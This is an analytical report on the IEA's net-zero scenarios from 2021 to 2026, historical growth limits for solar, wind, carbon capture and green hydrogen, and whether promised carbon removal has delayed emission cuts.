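Even that amount requires a new industry, because novel removal is only 0.002 billion tonnes today. It would have to grow about 32% a year for 25 years to get there, somewhat below the recent rate of 40%.

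### Too much carbon capture, or too little oil?

Oil producers thought the scenario unrealistic. In June 2021 the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, compared it to a sequel to the film *La La Land*. Producers worried that consumers would face shortages if investors took the roadmap as advice and stopped funding oil fields while demand kept growing.

The IEA accepted part of this argument. In its 2023 update, it said that existing oil and gas assets and approved projects still needed some investment, as reported by S&P Global (2023). Governments and companies would have to time the growth of clean energy and the decline of fossil fuels together to avoid price spikes or gluts. This addresses the danger of cutting supply before demand falls, but leaves open whether demand will fall as the scenario requires, which the oil producers mostly doubted.

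Climate campaigners had the opposite worry about carbon capture. The roadmap assumed that plants would capture roughly 7.5 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2050, about 150 times the capacity operating when the IEA updated the roadmap in 2023. The prospect of so much capture can help an oil or gas company justify a new field today, even if nobody ever builds the plants. *New IEA net zero report leaves big polluters less room to hide*, from Climate Home News, covered part of the update under the heading "Carbon capture hype".

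The IEA's scenario used half as much carbon capture as the typical IPCC scenario with the same goal. The summary of its 2023 report said that the history of carbon capture "has largely been one of underperformance". *IEA Net Zero Roadmap Update* (2023), from the international carbon capture research programme IEAGHG, interpreted this as under-deployment, since many existing projects had performed well. That may be fair to the engineers, but a plan that counts on a thousand capture plants fails whether they break down or are never built.

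### The 2023 update

The IEA's *Net Zero Roadmap* (2023) kept the 2050 goal but relied less on technologies still under development. Their share of the 2050 emissions reductions fell from almost half in the original roadmap to about 35%. Some of this change reflected progress, for example in battery chemistry, and some reflected stronger sales of technologies already on the market, especially solar panels.

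The IEA revised the main technologies in different directions:

- **Solar power and electric cars** together supply a third of the emission cuts up to 2030. Solar capacity grows fivefold in that time, and electric cars account for more than 65% of car sales by 2030. Planned factories for solar panels and batteries would be enough to supply the amounts needed in 2030.
- **Wind power** grows more slowly than in the 2021 version, because developers had run into difficulties that needed more government support.
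- **Nuclear power** has a larger role, following new support from governments.
- **Hydrogen and carbon capture** still supply a fifth of the reductions between 2030 and 2050, mainly in heavy industry and long-distance transport. They have a smaller role than in 2021, particularly in the early years, because both markets had developed more slowly than the IEA expected.

The remaining carbon capture would still be hard to achieve. IEAGHG noted that storage capacity would have to grow 20-fold by 2030, from 50 million tonnes a year to 1 billion, and that companies would need to build 20,000 to 40,000 km of pipelines. The IEA cut the role of gas-fired power stations with carbon capture but found more progress in cement and chemicals.

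These revisions show that when one technology falls behind in a goal-led scenario, the modeller has to rely more on another or cut demand further, because the end point is fixed. In 2023, solar power and electric cars were growing fast enough for the IEA to assign them some of the emissions cuts it had expected from wind, hydrogen and carbon capture. The updated scenario's choice of technologies was more believable, but the scenario also depended more on the continued success of technologies that were already doing well.

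The IEA also changed when different groups of countries had to reach net zero. Rich countries as a group now did so in 2045, China in 2050 and other countries later. Climate Home News pointed out that only a handful of European countries, including Germany, were aiming for 2045.

In the same report, the IEA modelled a case in which countries delayed stronger action until after 2030. To return to 1.5 °C, people would then have to remove almost 5 billion tonnes of CO2 every year in the second half of the century. The agency's head, Fatih Birol, said that "removing carbon from the atmosphere is very costly" and that the world should do everything possible to avoid emitting it. In 2023 the IEA still presented this delayed case as a warning, separate from its main scenario.

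### Solar ahead, most of the rest behind

Industry associations counted about 600 GW of new solar panels in 2024, so the world had nearly reached the 2030 milestone six years early. They counted only about 117 GW of new wind power. The table compares these and other results with the roadmap of 2021. (The milestones for electric cars and carbon capture come from the full report.)

| | 2021 roadmap | Result so far |
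|---|---|---|
| Solar power added | 630 GW a year by 2030 | About 600 GW in 2024 |
| Wind power added | 390 GW a year by 2030 | About 117 GW in 2024 |
| Electric share of car sales | Over 60% in 2030 | 25% in 2025, up from 5% in 2020 |
| Improvement in energy intensity | 4% a year to 2030 | Roughly 2% in 2025 |
| CO2 captured | About 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 | Room to store about 0.05 billion tonnes a year in 2023 |
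| Removal by BECCS and direct air capture | 1.9 billion tonnes in 2050 | Less than 0.002 billion tonnes a year |

The figure for energy intensity is an estimate. *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), from the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of energy companies, banks and other organisations, reports that energy supply grew by about 1% in 2025. If the world economy grew by about 3%, energy intensity improved by about 2%, half the rate in the roadmap.

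Electric cars are a less clear case than solar power. Their share of sales rose quickly, by 20 percentage points in five years, but it would need to rise another 35 points in the next five to reach 60%, or 40 to reach the 65% in the 2023 update. The Energy Transitions Commission expects a share of just over 25% in 2026, so the rise may be slowing.

The commission says that solar power, batteries and electric vehicles are still exceeding expectations, but the world is off track for its targets on renewables, efficiency and electrification. Progress is fast only where clean technology already makes economic sense. Factories also make solar panels and electric cars by the million, whereas each wind farm needs its own permits and grid connection.

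The growth of solar power has so far mostly slowed the growth of fossil fuels. *Global Energy Review 2026 Key findings* (Dodds, 2026), a post that reprints an IEA release, reports that solar was the largest source of growth in the world's energy supply in 2025, for the first time. But according to the Energy Transitions Commission, clean electricity met only about 40% of the growth in energy demand that year. Fossil fuels met much of the rest, whereas the roadmap had them already in steep decline by then. Companies have also kept approving new oil and gas fields, and China and India have kept building coal plants.

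*Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, by the American energy research institute RMI, compares this record with the IEA's other scenarios. Fast-improving clean technologies have grown much faster than in the exploratory scenarios, which start from current or stated policies, but not fast enough for net zero. An analyst who used the exploratory scenarios as forecasts would have badly underestimated solar power, but the net-zero scenario would have been wrong about most other things.

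### Giving up on limited overshoot

By 2025, rapid growth in solar power could no longer make up for delays elsewhere. In its November 2025 outlook, quoted in The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (2025), the IEA said that pathways with only a low overshoot "have now slipped out of reach". The UN Environment Programme reached a similar conclusion in October 2026.

The IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot* describes the new net-zero scenario, in which warming passes 1.5 °C around 2030, peaks at about 1.65 °C around 2050 and falls back below 1.5 °C by 2100. The IEA called some reliance on carbon removal "unavoidable" for this return and described the removal technologies as "expensive and unproven at scale".

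The scenario also requires more in the near term. Energy-related emissions fall from 38 billion tonnes in 2024 to about 18 billion in 2035, or roughly 6.6% a year. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's travel, emissions fell by only 5% to 6%. Renewable capacity reaches 19,600 GW in 2035, nearly four times its present level, so the world would have to add about 1,300 GW a year on average. In the 2021 roadmap, annual additions of solar and wind reached 1,020 GW by 2030.

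At 0.05 °C for every 100 billion tonnes of CO2, lowering the temperature by 0.15 °C takes about 300 billion tonnes of net removal, or less with deeper methane cuts. Over the 50 years after 2050, that averages 6 billion tonnes a year, which is three times the total removal in 2050 in the first roadmap and somewhat more than in the delayed case of 2023.

The purpose of carbon removal also changed. In 2021 it balanced emissions that the IEA thought too hard to eliminate by 2050, but now it must also reverse warming that has already happened. The IEA has cut the share of 2050 emission reductions that come from unready technologies to 35%, but that figure does not reflect this change because most of the cooling comes after 2050.

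*COP31* (2026), from the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth*, reports figures from the *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026. Warming in the net-zero scenario now peaks at about 1.7 °C before falling below 1.5 °C by 2100. This increases the net removal needed after 2050 to about 8 billion tonnes a year. Oil and gas demand falls by around 4% a year over the next decade and 7% a year after that, which would leave about a quarter of today's demand in 2050. In the scenario, no long-lead-time conventional oil or gas projects need approval, but companies continue to invest in existing fields.

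Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, a Carbon Brief article on the same outlook, that the overshoot lasts for decades. The scenario still works back from 1.5 °C in 2100 but starts from the current energy system, so each update begins from a worse position with less time. The IEA has kept the temperature for 2100 fixed and let the peak rise. Modellers made the same kind of choice when they set a limit for 2100 and let the solver exceed it before then, but the IEA made it because emissions had not fallen, and said so openly.

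Governments still draw targets from the scenario. In it, electricity supplies 35% of final energy in 2035, up from 23% in 2025, and the Turkish hosts of COP31, the 2026 UN climate conference, promoted a voluntary pledge to reach the same share. According to Evans, the conference failed to adopt it as a common goal. Electricity's share reaches only 28% in the IEA's Current Policies Scenario and 29% in its Stated Policies Scenario. Reaching 35% would take about $800 billion of investment a year, nearly three times the recent average.

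### The return of the Current Policies Scenario

Until 2020, the IEA's outlooks regularly included a Current Policies Scenario, which assumed that governments would add nothing to the laws already in force. According to The Irish Times, the agency dropped it after campaigners said it understated the growth of renewable energy. The Institute for Energy Research, an American group that favours fossil fuels, argues that the outlooks became unrealistic once the IEA replaced that scenario with one in which governments keep their pledges.

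The dispute grew when the IEA projected that demand for oil, gas and coal would peak before 2030. Some Republicans in the United States said such projections discouraged investment in fossil fuels, and in 2024 a committee of the House of Representatives pressed the IEA to restore the old scenario. In July 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the projected peak "total nonsense" and said the United States, which pays 14% of the agency's budget, would either reform the IEA or withdraw. The IEA brought the scenario back in November 2025.

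The IEA denied it had done so because of American pressure. It said the outlook had become more uncertain, and that it had consulted all its member governments, which were interested in seeing several scenarios. Birol said the agency was just presenting the scenarios, without assigning probabilities to them.

Critics did not believe this. Bill Hare, head of the climate research institute Climate Analytics (2025), said President Trump had pressured the IEA to "resurrect a zombie scenario". Campaigners at Oil Change International made the same accusation in Common Dreams' *WEO shows oil and coal still set to peak* (2025), but added that the IEA did not present the scenario as business as usual. The IEA did give it prominence, though. Carbon Brief's *IEA*, an article on the 2025 outlook, reports that it was the first scenario discussed in detail and the first in the data tables.

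The timing and the threat make it likely that American pressure played some part, though neither proves that the IEA gave in. However, the agency kept the net-zero scenario, which the US government did not want, and oil demand still levelled off around 2030 in the Stated Policies Scenario. A scenario of unchanged laws is also reasonable to publish, because governments do not always pass the laws they propose and sometimes repeal old ones.

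The scenario's assumptions are easier to judge than the motives behind it. In *IEA’s bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump*, the energy columnist Bousso (2025) accepts that earlier outlooks were probably too optimistic about climate policy, but finds several of the new assumptions hard to defend. In the scenario, electric cars reach 90% of sales in China and the European Union by 2035 but stay at around 15% in countries such as the United States and India. Batteries are getting cheaper everywhere, so the laws alone don't explain why buyers in those countries would stop switching.

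RMI also points out that the IEA itself says it projects slower adoption of new technologies in this scenario than in recent years. The scenario's name suggests that the IEA simply left today's laws in place, but the IEA also assumed that obstacles would slow clean technology. Someone who reads the scenario as a neutral baseline will overestimate future oil demand, just as someone who reads the net-zero scenario as a forecast will underestimate it.

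The IEA kept the Current Policies Scenario in 2026. That scenario leads to about 2.9 °C of warming by 2100, compared with about 2.5 °C in the Stated Policies Scenario. A crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas, had begun in late February and caused what the agency called the largest energy shock in history. But Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little from the year before.

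The agency added a separate case in which fuel-importing countries respond more strongly to the shock. In those countries, sales of electric vehicles in 2035 are about 10% higher than in the Stated Policies Scenario, and sales of heat pumps about 50% higher. Birol told Carbon Brief that the crisis was "turbocharging" the switch to electricity, and the IEA thought global CO2 emissions might have peaked in 2025. But *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite* (2026), an article on the French energy news site Révolution Énergétique, reports that emissions would stay near 38 billion tonnes a year until 2050 under current policies. Policies that governments have formally proposed would lower them only to about 30 billion.

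## Were the assumed rates of building clean energy realistic?

Modellers assumed slower growth for solar power and batteries than the world has achieved, and much faster growth for carbon capture and clean hydrogen than companies have managed. Researchers check such assumptions by comparing the fastest growth in a pathway with the fastest growth of earlier technologies, adjusted for the size of the energy system.

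### Measuring growth on an S-curve

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. At first companies build a few projects, often with subsidies, and growth is slow and erratic. Once costs fall and suppliers gain experience, growth takes off and is nearly exponential for some years. Later the best sites run out, opponents organise or the market fills up, and growth slows until it stops. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic function:

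C(t) = Cmax / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

C(t) is the amount in use in year t, Cmax is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and t0 is the year in which the technology reaches half its ceiling. The curve is steepest in that year, when the amount added is

G = k · Cmax / 4

Researchers then divide G by the size of the market, usually total electricity supply. This lets them compare Ireland with China, or nuclear power in 1980 with carbon capture in 2045.

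Suppose a country uses 100 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year, and the curve that best fits its wind power has a ceiling of 20 TWh and a k of 0.2. The steepest growth is 0.2 × 20 / 4 = 1 TWh a year, or 1% of the country's supply. If a pathway needs wind to provide an extra 3% of supply every year, that is three times the country's fastest growth.

Percentage growth rates can mislead. Wind power in this country grows by about 22% a year when it is tiny and by only about 10% a year at the midpoint, even though the country is building more than ever by then.

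### Wind and solar power in 60 countries

Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, fitted growth curves to the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95% of the world's electricity. They explain the results in Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* In most of the countries where wind or solar was growing steadily, the curve had already passed its steepest point. The peaks were low:

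| Steepest growth, as a share of electricity supply per year | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Average country | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Leading large country | 1.5% (United Kingdom) | 1.1% (Japan) |
| Leading small country | 2.6% (Ireland) | 1.8% (Chile) |

In at least half of the 1.5 °C and 2 °C scenarios, wind or solar power grows faster across the world or a whole continent than it had grown in any large country. In about a quarter of them, solar power worldwide grows by more than 3.3% of electricity supply a year, three times Japan's peak rate.

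Cherp and colleagues found that clean energy did not grow faster in poorer countries, although many people had expected it to because these countries could buy cheaper equipment and learn from the pioneers. Solar power seemed to grow more slowly in countries that started later. The researchers suggest that the political and economic conditions that delayed the start also slowed later growth.

Solar power has since outgrown these figures. According to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), solar panels produced 600 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) puts world electricity generation in 2025 at 32,402 TWh, so the increase was about 1.9% of supply. By this measure, solar power grew faster worldwide than in Japan at its peak and about as fast as in Chile, even though the world total includes countries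 with hardly any solar power.

This is one year's increase, whereas Cherp's team measured the peaks of fitted curves. The year 2025 was also unusual. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) reports that China installed nearly 370 of the 605 gigawatts (GW) added worldwide. Developers there hurried to finish projects before competitive auctions replaced fixed prices, and building slowed in the second half of the year. But the European Union, where solar power took off early, also installed more than ever before.

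The result exposes a weakness in the method, because a fitted ceiling depends heavily on the last few data points, as Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply*. If a government cuts subsidies for three years, the curve flattens and a pause looks like the end of growth. A peak estimated this way shows how fast a country has grown so far, and the country may well exceed it later.

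Growth is still far below the rates in the most demanding scenarios. An increase of 3.3% of today's supply would be about 1,070 TWh a year, nearly 80% more than the increase in 2025.

### Carbon capture

Carbon capture has barely started to grow, so nobody can fit a whole S-curve to it. *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) instead splits the technology's future into three stages and uses different historical evidence to limit each one.

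1. **Until 2030**, capacity depends on how many planned projects companies finish. Between 1972 and 2018 they failed to build 88% of the carbon capture capacity they had planned. As an optimistic comparison, Kazlou's team used early American nuclear power, where the failure rate was 45%.
2. **From 2030 to 2040**, capacity grows by the same percentage each year as nuclear, wind or solar power did when they had a similar share of their market.
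3. **After 2040**, the largest yearly addition, as a share of all the CO2 that plants could capture, is no bigger than the peak growth of nuclear, wind or solar power as a share of electricity supply.

Plants that could capture 0.04 billion tonnes of CO2 a year were running in 2022, and companies planned to add about 0.3 billion by 2030. If 88% of the plans fail again, the total in 2030 will be about 0.07 billion. If the plans double and only 45% fail, it will be 0.37 billion (0.04 + 0.55 × 0.6). The median 1.5 °C pathway in the IPCC's 2022 database has 0.9 billion in 2030, and the IEA's net-zero scenario still had 1 billion after its 2023 update.

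Carbon capture capacity could reach 0.95 to 4.3 billion tonnes a year by 2040. The median 1.5 °C pathway, at 3.8 billion, is within that range, but most pathways get there by building too much too early. Of the 1.5 °C pathways, 76% have an unrealistic amount of carbon capture by 2030, and another 14% grow too fast in the following decade, which leaves 10%. After the third stage, 4% remain, compared with 14% of 2 °C pathways and 10% of the two groups together.

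The pathways that pass all three tests capture much less CO2. Nearly all pathways in the full set store less than about 1,430 billion tonnes by 2100, while nearly all those that pass store less than 590 billion. Only one pathway that keeps to 1.5 °C with no or limited overshoot passes, a low-energy pathway that uses no carbon capture. The median of Gidden and colleagues' Highest Ambition scenarios is also below 590 billion tonnes, though the highest is far above it.

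Kazlou and colleagues tried 36 combinations of assumptions, because the choice of comparison affects the result. The most generous combination assumes that companies finish every planned project and that carbon capture then spreads as fast as the scrubbers that remove sulphur from power station smoke. About half the pathways pass under these assumptions, and nearly all of those store less than 1,080 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. Kazlou's team call this case highly unrealistic, because a scrubber needs no pipelines or underground storage and costs less to build.

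The main comparison, with nuclear power in the 1970s, may be generous to carbon capture. Nuclear power grew quickly then because electricity demand was rising and oil was expensive, while no energy crisis is pushing companies to capture CO2. But most of the failed projects were at power stations, and today's plans are more varied. Adjusting for this lowers the expected failure rate to 76%, which raises the 2030 figure only from 0.07 to 0.11 billion tonnes with the plans announced by 2022. The finding that most pathways build too much carbon capture by 2030 holds with either failure rate.

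### Green hydrogen

Green hydrogen comes from electrolysers that run on renewable electricity. In many net-zero scenarios it replaces fossil fuels in steelmaking, shipping and aviation, where batteries or direct electricity are hard to use. In 2021 the world had about 0.6 GW of electrolysers, and capacity would have to grow 6,000- to 8,000-fold by 2050 to match scenarios such as the IEA's.

Odenweller and colleagues estimated how fast green hydrogen capacity might grow if it expanded as quickly as wind and solar power did. They took growth rates from 1995–2010, when both grew fastest in percentage terms, and estimated the 2023 starting capacity from lists of announced projects. They then drew 10,000 random pairs of starting capacity and growth rate and projected each along an S-curve. Because green hydrogen has almost no market yet, they let the curve's ceiling rise over time in line with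 government targets and scenario figures.

Although growth averaged 39% a year worldwide, there was at least a 75% chance that green hydrogen would supply less than 1% of the world's final energy until 2035. By 2040 the middle half of the results ranged from 0.7% to 3.3%, so a steelmaker deciding today whether to switch to hydrogen cannot know if there will be enough. These results all assumed continuous government support.

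Early results have been worse than the earlier study allowed for. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt followed 190 projects due to open in 2023. In 2021, companies had announced 4.3 GW for 2023, but they finished 0.3 GW, or 7%, on time. Total capacity reached about 0.92 GW, whereas the earlier study's starting values averaged 3.5 GW and went no lower than 1.02 GW.

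Companies' plans for hydrogen projects by 2030 rose from 161 GW to 422 GW in three years, more than the 350 GW in the median scenario from energy agencies and companies. But 97% of those plans were still ideas or feasibility studies, and projects at that stage had almost never opened on time. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that building all the announced projects would require about $1.3 trillion in subsidies unless governments put a price on carbon.

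### Solar power and batteries outran the scenarios

Critics were already making the opposite complaint about the models. Creutzig and colleagues argued in 2017 that modellers underestimated solar power, and other researchers pointed to its rapidly falling cost. On solar power they were right. RFF's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), from the American research institute Resources for the Future, compares the IEA's old scenarios with later events. In 2012 the agency published a goal-led scenario for keeping warming below 2 °C:

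| | IEA 2 °C scenario of 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 2,200 TWh in 2035 | 2,723 TWh in 2025 |
| Wind power | About 2,400 TWh in 2025 | 2,500 TWh in 2024 |
| Coal | Use falls by about 2% a year | Use reached a record in 2024 |

Solar power passed the IEA scenario's figure for 2035 ten years early. The modellers were looking for enough clean energy to meet a climate goal, but they still did not expect solar panels to become so cheap so quickly. The scenario had solar output growing by 14% a year, which doubles it about every five years. Over the past two decades, it has grown by more than 35% a year, doubling in a little over two years. The scenario was about right on wind. The extra solar power did not bring the scenario's emission cuts, because coal use grew too.

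Projections for batteries, like those for solar power, have risen sharply. According to pv magazine, companies added 108 GW of battery storage in 2025, 40% more than the year before. The IEA's projection of battery capacity in 2050 under stated policies rose by 161% between its 2022 and 2025 outlooks, and its projection of Chinese solar power in 2050 rose by 157%. Projections that are too low can leave a pathway with more BECCS than it needs.

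The IEA now expects yearly solar additions to stop growing. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports a forecast of 3,600 GW of new panels between 2026 and 2031, or about 600 GW a year, the same as in 2025. On an S-curve, constant yearly additions mean solar power has reached its steepest point. The IEA's record gives reason to doubt the forecast, but China's slowdown after its rush in 2025 makes it plausible.

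If additions do level off, solar power will fall behind the net-zero scenario again. In the 2025 edition, solar output grows by about 12% a year, from 2,100 TWh in 2024 to about 40,000 TWh in 2050, which is more than all the electricity the world generates today. That growth rate is well below the earlier 35%, but output would have to rise by an average of about 1,450 TWh a year, compared with 600 TWh in 2025.

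### Why factory products did better than custom plants

Solar panels are small, standard factory products, while carbon capture plants are large projects designed for one site, and this difference affects how quickly companies learn. Roughly 1.3 billion solar panels were installed in 2025, assuming about 450 watts each. The carbon capture capacity running in 2022 was equivalent to about 40 plants, assuming a typical plant handles a million tonnes of CO2 a year.

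Costs tend to fall by a similar percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, the ten doublings that took solar capacity from 2.8 GW to today's 2,800 GW would have cut its cost by almost 90%. Starting from 40 plants, companies would have to build about 40,000 to double ten times, far more than any realistic pathway includes. Each plant also takes about five years from announcement to completion, so companies are slow to apply what they learn from one plant to the next.

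A factory that makes a bad batch of solar panels can also fix the fault and carry on, but when a company cancels a capture plant, the plan loses a million tonnes of capture a year, and a pipeline that other plants might have needed loses its customer. Researchers have found high failure rates for complex, custom-built technologies, and Odenweller and Ueckerdt note that these rates do not apply to solar and wind power.

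Size and standard design are only part of the explanation. Cherp's team found that solar power, measured in electricity, had not grown faster than wind, even though a wind turbine is much bigger than a solar panel. Once panels are cheap, permits, grid connections and politics can limit how fast solar grows. Factories can mass-produce the core of an electrolyser, but engineers have to design much of the surrounding plant for each site, and hydrogen has fallen short by about as much as carbon capture.

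How fast a clean technology can grow depends on buyers as much as factories. Wind and solar companies had customers from the start, and a grid to reach them. A hydrogen company needs a steelworks that has rebuilt its furnaces and a pipeline to connect them. The steelworks won't rebuild until it can count on the hydrogen, and nobody will build the pipeline until both are ready. Carbon capture has the same problem with pipelines and storage. A modeller who sets similar growth limits for solar power, hydrogen and carbon capture is therefore likely to set the limit too low for solar and too high for the other two.

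### Could an emergency effort beat the historical rates?

These comparisons use technologies that spread in fairly normal times. Someone who thinks governments should treat climate change as an emergency could argue that they show only what half-hearted efforts achieve. During the Second World War, American factories raised aircraft production enormously, which no S-curve fitted to data from the 1930s would have predicted.

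Odenweller and colleagues tested this objection by replacing the growth rates of wind and solar power with those of 11 exceptional cases, including American warplanes and cargo ships, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail, smartphones and internet hosts. This raised the average growth rate from 39% to 126% a year. Of these cases, only American wartime production grew by more than 100% a year. The researchers left out COVID-19 vaccinations, which spread faster still, because the circumstances were too different.

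Emergency growth made a large difference:

| Green hydrogen | Growth like wind and solar | Emergency growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the EU's 2030 target of 100 GW | 0.2% | 49% |
| Median year of fastest building worldwide | 2045 | Before 2035 |
| Chance of the IEA's 850 GW worldwide by 2030 | Not given | 18% |

The objection is therefore partly right. A determined effort could bring large-scale hydrogen forward by ten years or more, and a planner who assumed that hydrogen could grow no faster than solar power did would miss this. But the IEA's 2030 figure was unlikely to be reached even if the whole world matched the fastest build-outs of the past century.

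The slow start makes it even harder. At 126% a year, capacity grows about 300-fold in seven years. If growth didn't slow, the 3.5 GW that the researchers expected for 2023 would become about 1,050 GW in 2030. The 0.92 GW that companies actually had would become about 280 GW, a third of what the IEA's scenario needed. An emergency effort that starts later has a smaller base to grow from or fewer years to grow.

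Some of the historical rates already reflect responses to crises. Governments backed nuclear power strongly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and Europe's recent growth in renewable energy is partly a response to an energy crisis. Wartime production also differed from what climate pathways require. A single government bought all the aircraft and ships, factories had to keep up the pace for only a few years, and the country had agreed on the goal. Carbon capture would have to grow for decades in dozens of countries, most of which have no buyer for it.

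A pathway can reasonably include emergency growth if its publishers say that the pathway requires it. Most readers of a chart showing carbon capture reaching a billion tonnes by 2030 would not guess that it assumes a far higher project success rate than the industry has ever achieved.

### How fast would emissions have to fall?

Emissions depend on closing old plants as well as building new ones. In the IEA's 2025 net-zero scenario, according to RFF, emissions fall by 13.4% a year until 2050. The largest annual fall this century was 5%, in the pandemic year of 2020.

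The gap is real, but the 13.4% overstates it. Each year's percentage cut is taken from a smaller total, so cutting the last remaining emissions raises the average rate sharply. At 13.4% a year, 38 billion tonnes in 2024 becomes about 0.9 billion in 2050. If the scenario ended at half that amount, the yearly rate would be almost 16%, although the world would have cut only 0.45 billion tonnes more.

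In tonnes, which give a fairer comparison, the scenario's cuts between 2024 and 2035 average 1.8 billion a year, about as much as emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic. The world would need a cut that size every year for 11 years, while people travelled and worked as usual. Instead, energy-related emissions rose to 38.7 billion tonnes in 2025.

The difficulty is clearest for coal, whose use falls by more than 8% a year in the scenario, although the largest yearly fall this century was 3%. Growth-curve studies do not test such declines, because they measure how quickly people adopt new technologies. Companies can add solar panels without anyone closing a coal plant, especially where electricity demand is growing. Owners also lose money if they close a coal plant that could run for decades more.

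## Did the promise of later removal weaken action now?

Pathways with large removals later in the century have slower near-term emission cuts than pathways without them. It is much harder to tell whether governments cut less as a result. Experiments on public opinion have had mixed results, and the largest found almost no effect. The argument that the prospect of removal slowed governments rests mainly on the history of climate policy, which has more than one explanation.

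### How a promise could slow emission cuts

Mitigation deterrence is the weakening of emission cuts now by the prospect of removals later. Some researchers call it moral hazard, an insurance term for people taking more risks once someone else will bear the cost. The argument has four steps:

1. Modelled pathways meet a temperature goal with the help of large removals after 2050.
2. Policymakers take this to mean that they can cut emissions less now and still meet the goal.
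3. The removals do not arrive on the scale that the pathways assumed.
4. The extra CO2 stays in the air, and the world warms more than it would have if nobody had counted on removal.

The dispute is about whether policymakers cut emissions less because they expect removal later. Nobody disputes that the pathways contain removals, and the extra warming follows from the carbon budget. Novel removal is also far behind the amounts in the scenarios.

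Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, distinguish two ways the promise of removal could weaken action now. In intertemporal deterrence, a government might let a coal plant run for another 20 years because it expects BECCS to remove the CO2 in 2070. In sectoral deterrence, one industry, such as aviation, cuts its emissions less because someone else removes CO2 at the same time. This is easier to defend because people can check each year whether the removal happened, whereas they would have to wait decades to check it for the coal plant.

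### Targets and technologies since 1992

In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson (2020) trace the argument back to well before BECCS. They divide climate policy into five periods. In each, negotiators expressed the goal in a new way, and modellers and engineers offered technologies that suited it.

| Period | How negotiators expressed the goal | Technologies that promised to help |
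|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable greenhouse gas levels | Nuclear power, efficiency, forests |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, CCS |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A concentration of CO2 in the air | CCS on fossil fuels, BECCS |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A carbon budget | Negative emissions, mostly BECCS |
| Paris, 2015 | A limit on temperature | BECCS, direct air capture and other removal methods |

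The way negotiators express a goal affects which technologies look useful. Removal in 2080 doesn't help a country that must cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, but if the world must reach a certain concentration by 2100, a tonne removed in 2080 counts roughly as much as a tonne never emitted. The switch to concentrations and budgets gave late removal a value it didn't have under percentage cuts.

McLaren and Markusson describe a similar cycle for each technology. Modellers add the technology because it makes the goal cheaper to reach, and the models then show slower emissions cuts in the near term. Emissions keep rising while the technology fails to spread. After some years, the models can no longer reach the goal without it.

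McLaren and Markusson's most concrete example is carbon capture at coal plants. In the 2000s, companies proposed "capture-ready" power stations, to which they could add capture equipment later. McLaren and Markusson say this promise helped companies keep building fossil fuel plants, while capture itself got little further than research facilities.

They call such proposals "technologies of prevarication" but don't accuse anyone of lying. In *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises* (2020), a plain-language account of the same research, McLaren says the pattern does not depend on deliberate efforts to slow action. Engineers and modellers can make a promise in good faith, and its effect on policy may become visible only afterwards.

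Promises and delay went together for decades, but this history is weaker evidence that the promises caused the delay. Governments may have delayed for their own reasons, and modellers may then have added technologies to keep the goal within reach. McLaren and Markusson think that influence ran in both directions. Their list also consists mostly of promises that disappointed. Solar power was once a promise, and it grew faster than the scenarios projected because governments paid companies to install panels while the panels were still expensive. Promises of future technology don't always replace action, and may do so mainly when nobody has to start building.

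The dispute also concerns the role of advisers. Soon after the Paris Agreement, Tim Kruger, Oliver Geden and Steve Rayner published an article on the website of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford University. Geden was then head of the EU division at a German foreign policy institute. They noted that the scenarios assumed 600 to 800 billion tonnes of negative emissions, and called this "magical thinking". They said modellers who assume what they want to happen are like a defeated leader giving orders to armies that no longer exist.

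Kruger, Geden and Rayner expected modellers to reply that without removal the goals would look hopeless and people would give up. They answered that keeping up hope is not the purpose of a model. They wanted the IPCC to leave removal out of its scenarios until someone had shown that it could work at scale. Policymakers would then have to pay to develop the technology or explain how they would meet their targets without it. This is a stronger criticism than the finding that modellers calibrated their work to political needs, because it also blames advisers for protecting governments from an unwelcome answer.

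Geden did not oppose removal itself, and in a 2025 paper he and a colleague argued that returning to 1.5 °C requires targets for net-negative emissions. This is consistent with his criticism of the scenarios, since in both cases he wanted governments to take responsibility for removals that the scenarios had only assumed.

### Experiments on public opinion

If voters hear that machines and forests can take CO2 out of the air, they may worry less about climate change and support fewer emission cuts. But they might instead worry more and support more cuts, because they conclude that the problem must be serious if scientists are considering such measures.

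Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR)*, surveyed 984 American adults online. They gave participants information about different forms of removal, then measured how threatening climate change seemed and how much people supported policies to cut emissions. Information about certain forms of removal made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly lowered support for cuts.

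The researchers estimated the indirect effect that ran through people's sense of threat. Information can also change support in other ways, so a fall through this one route doesn't prove that overall support fell by as much.

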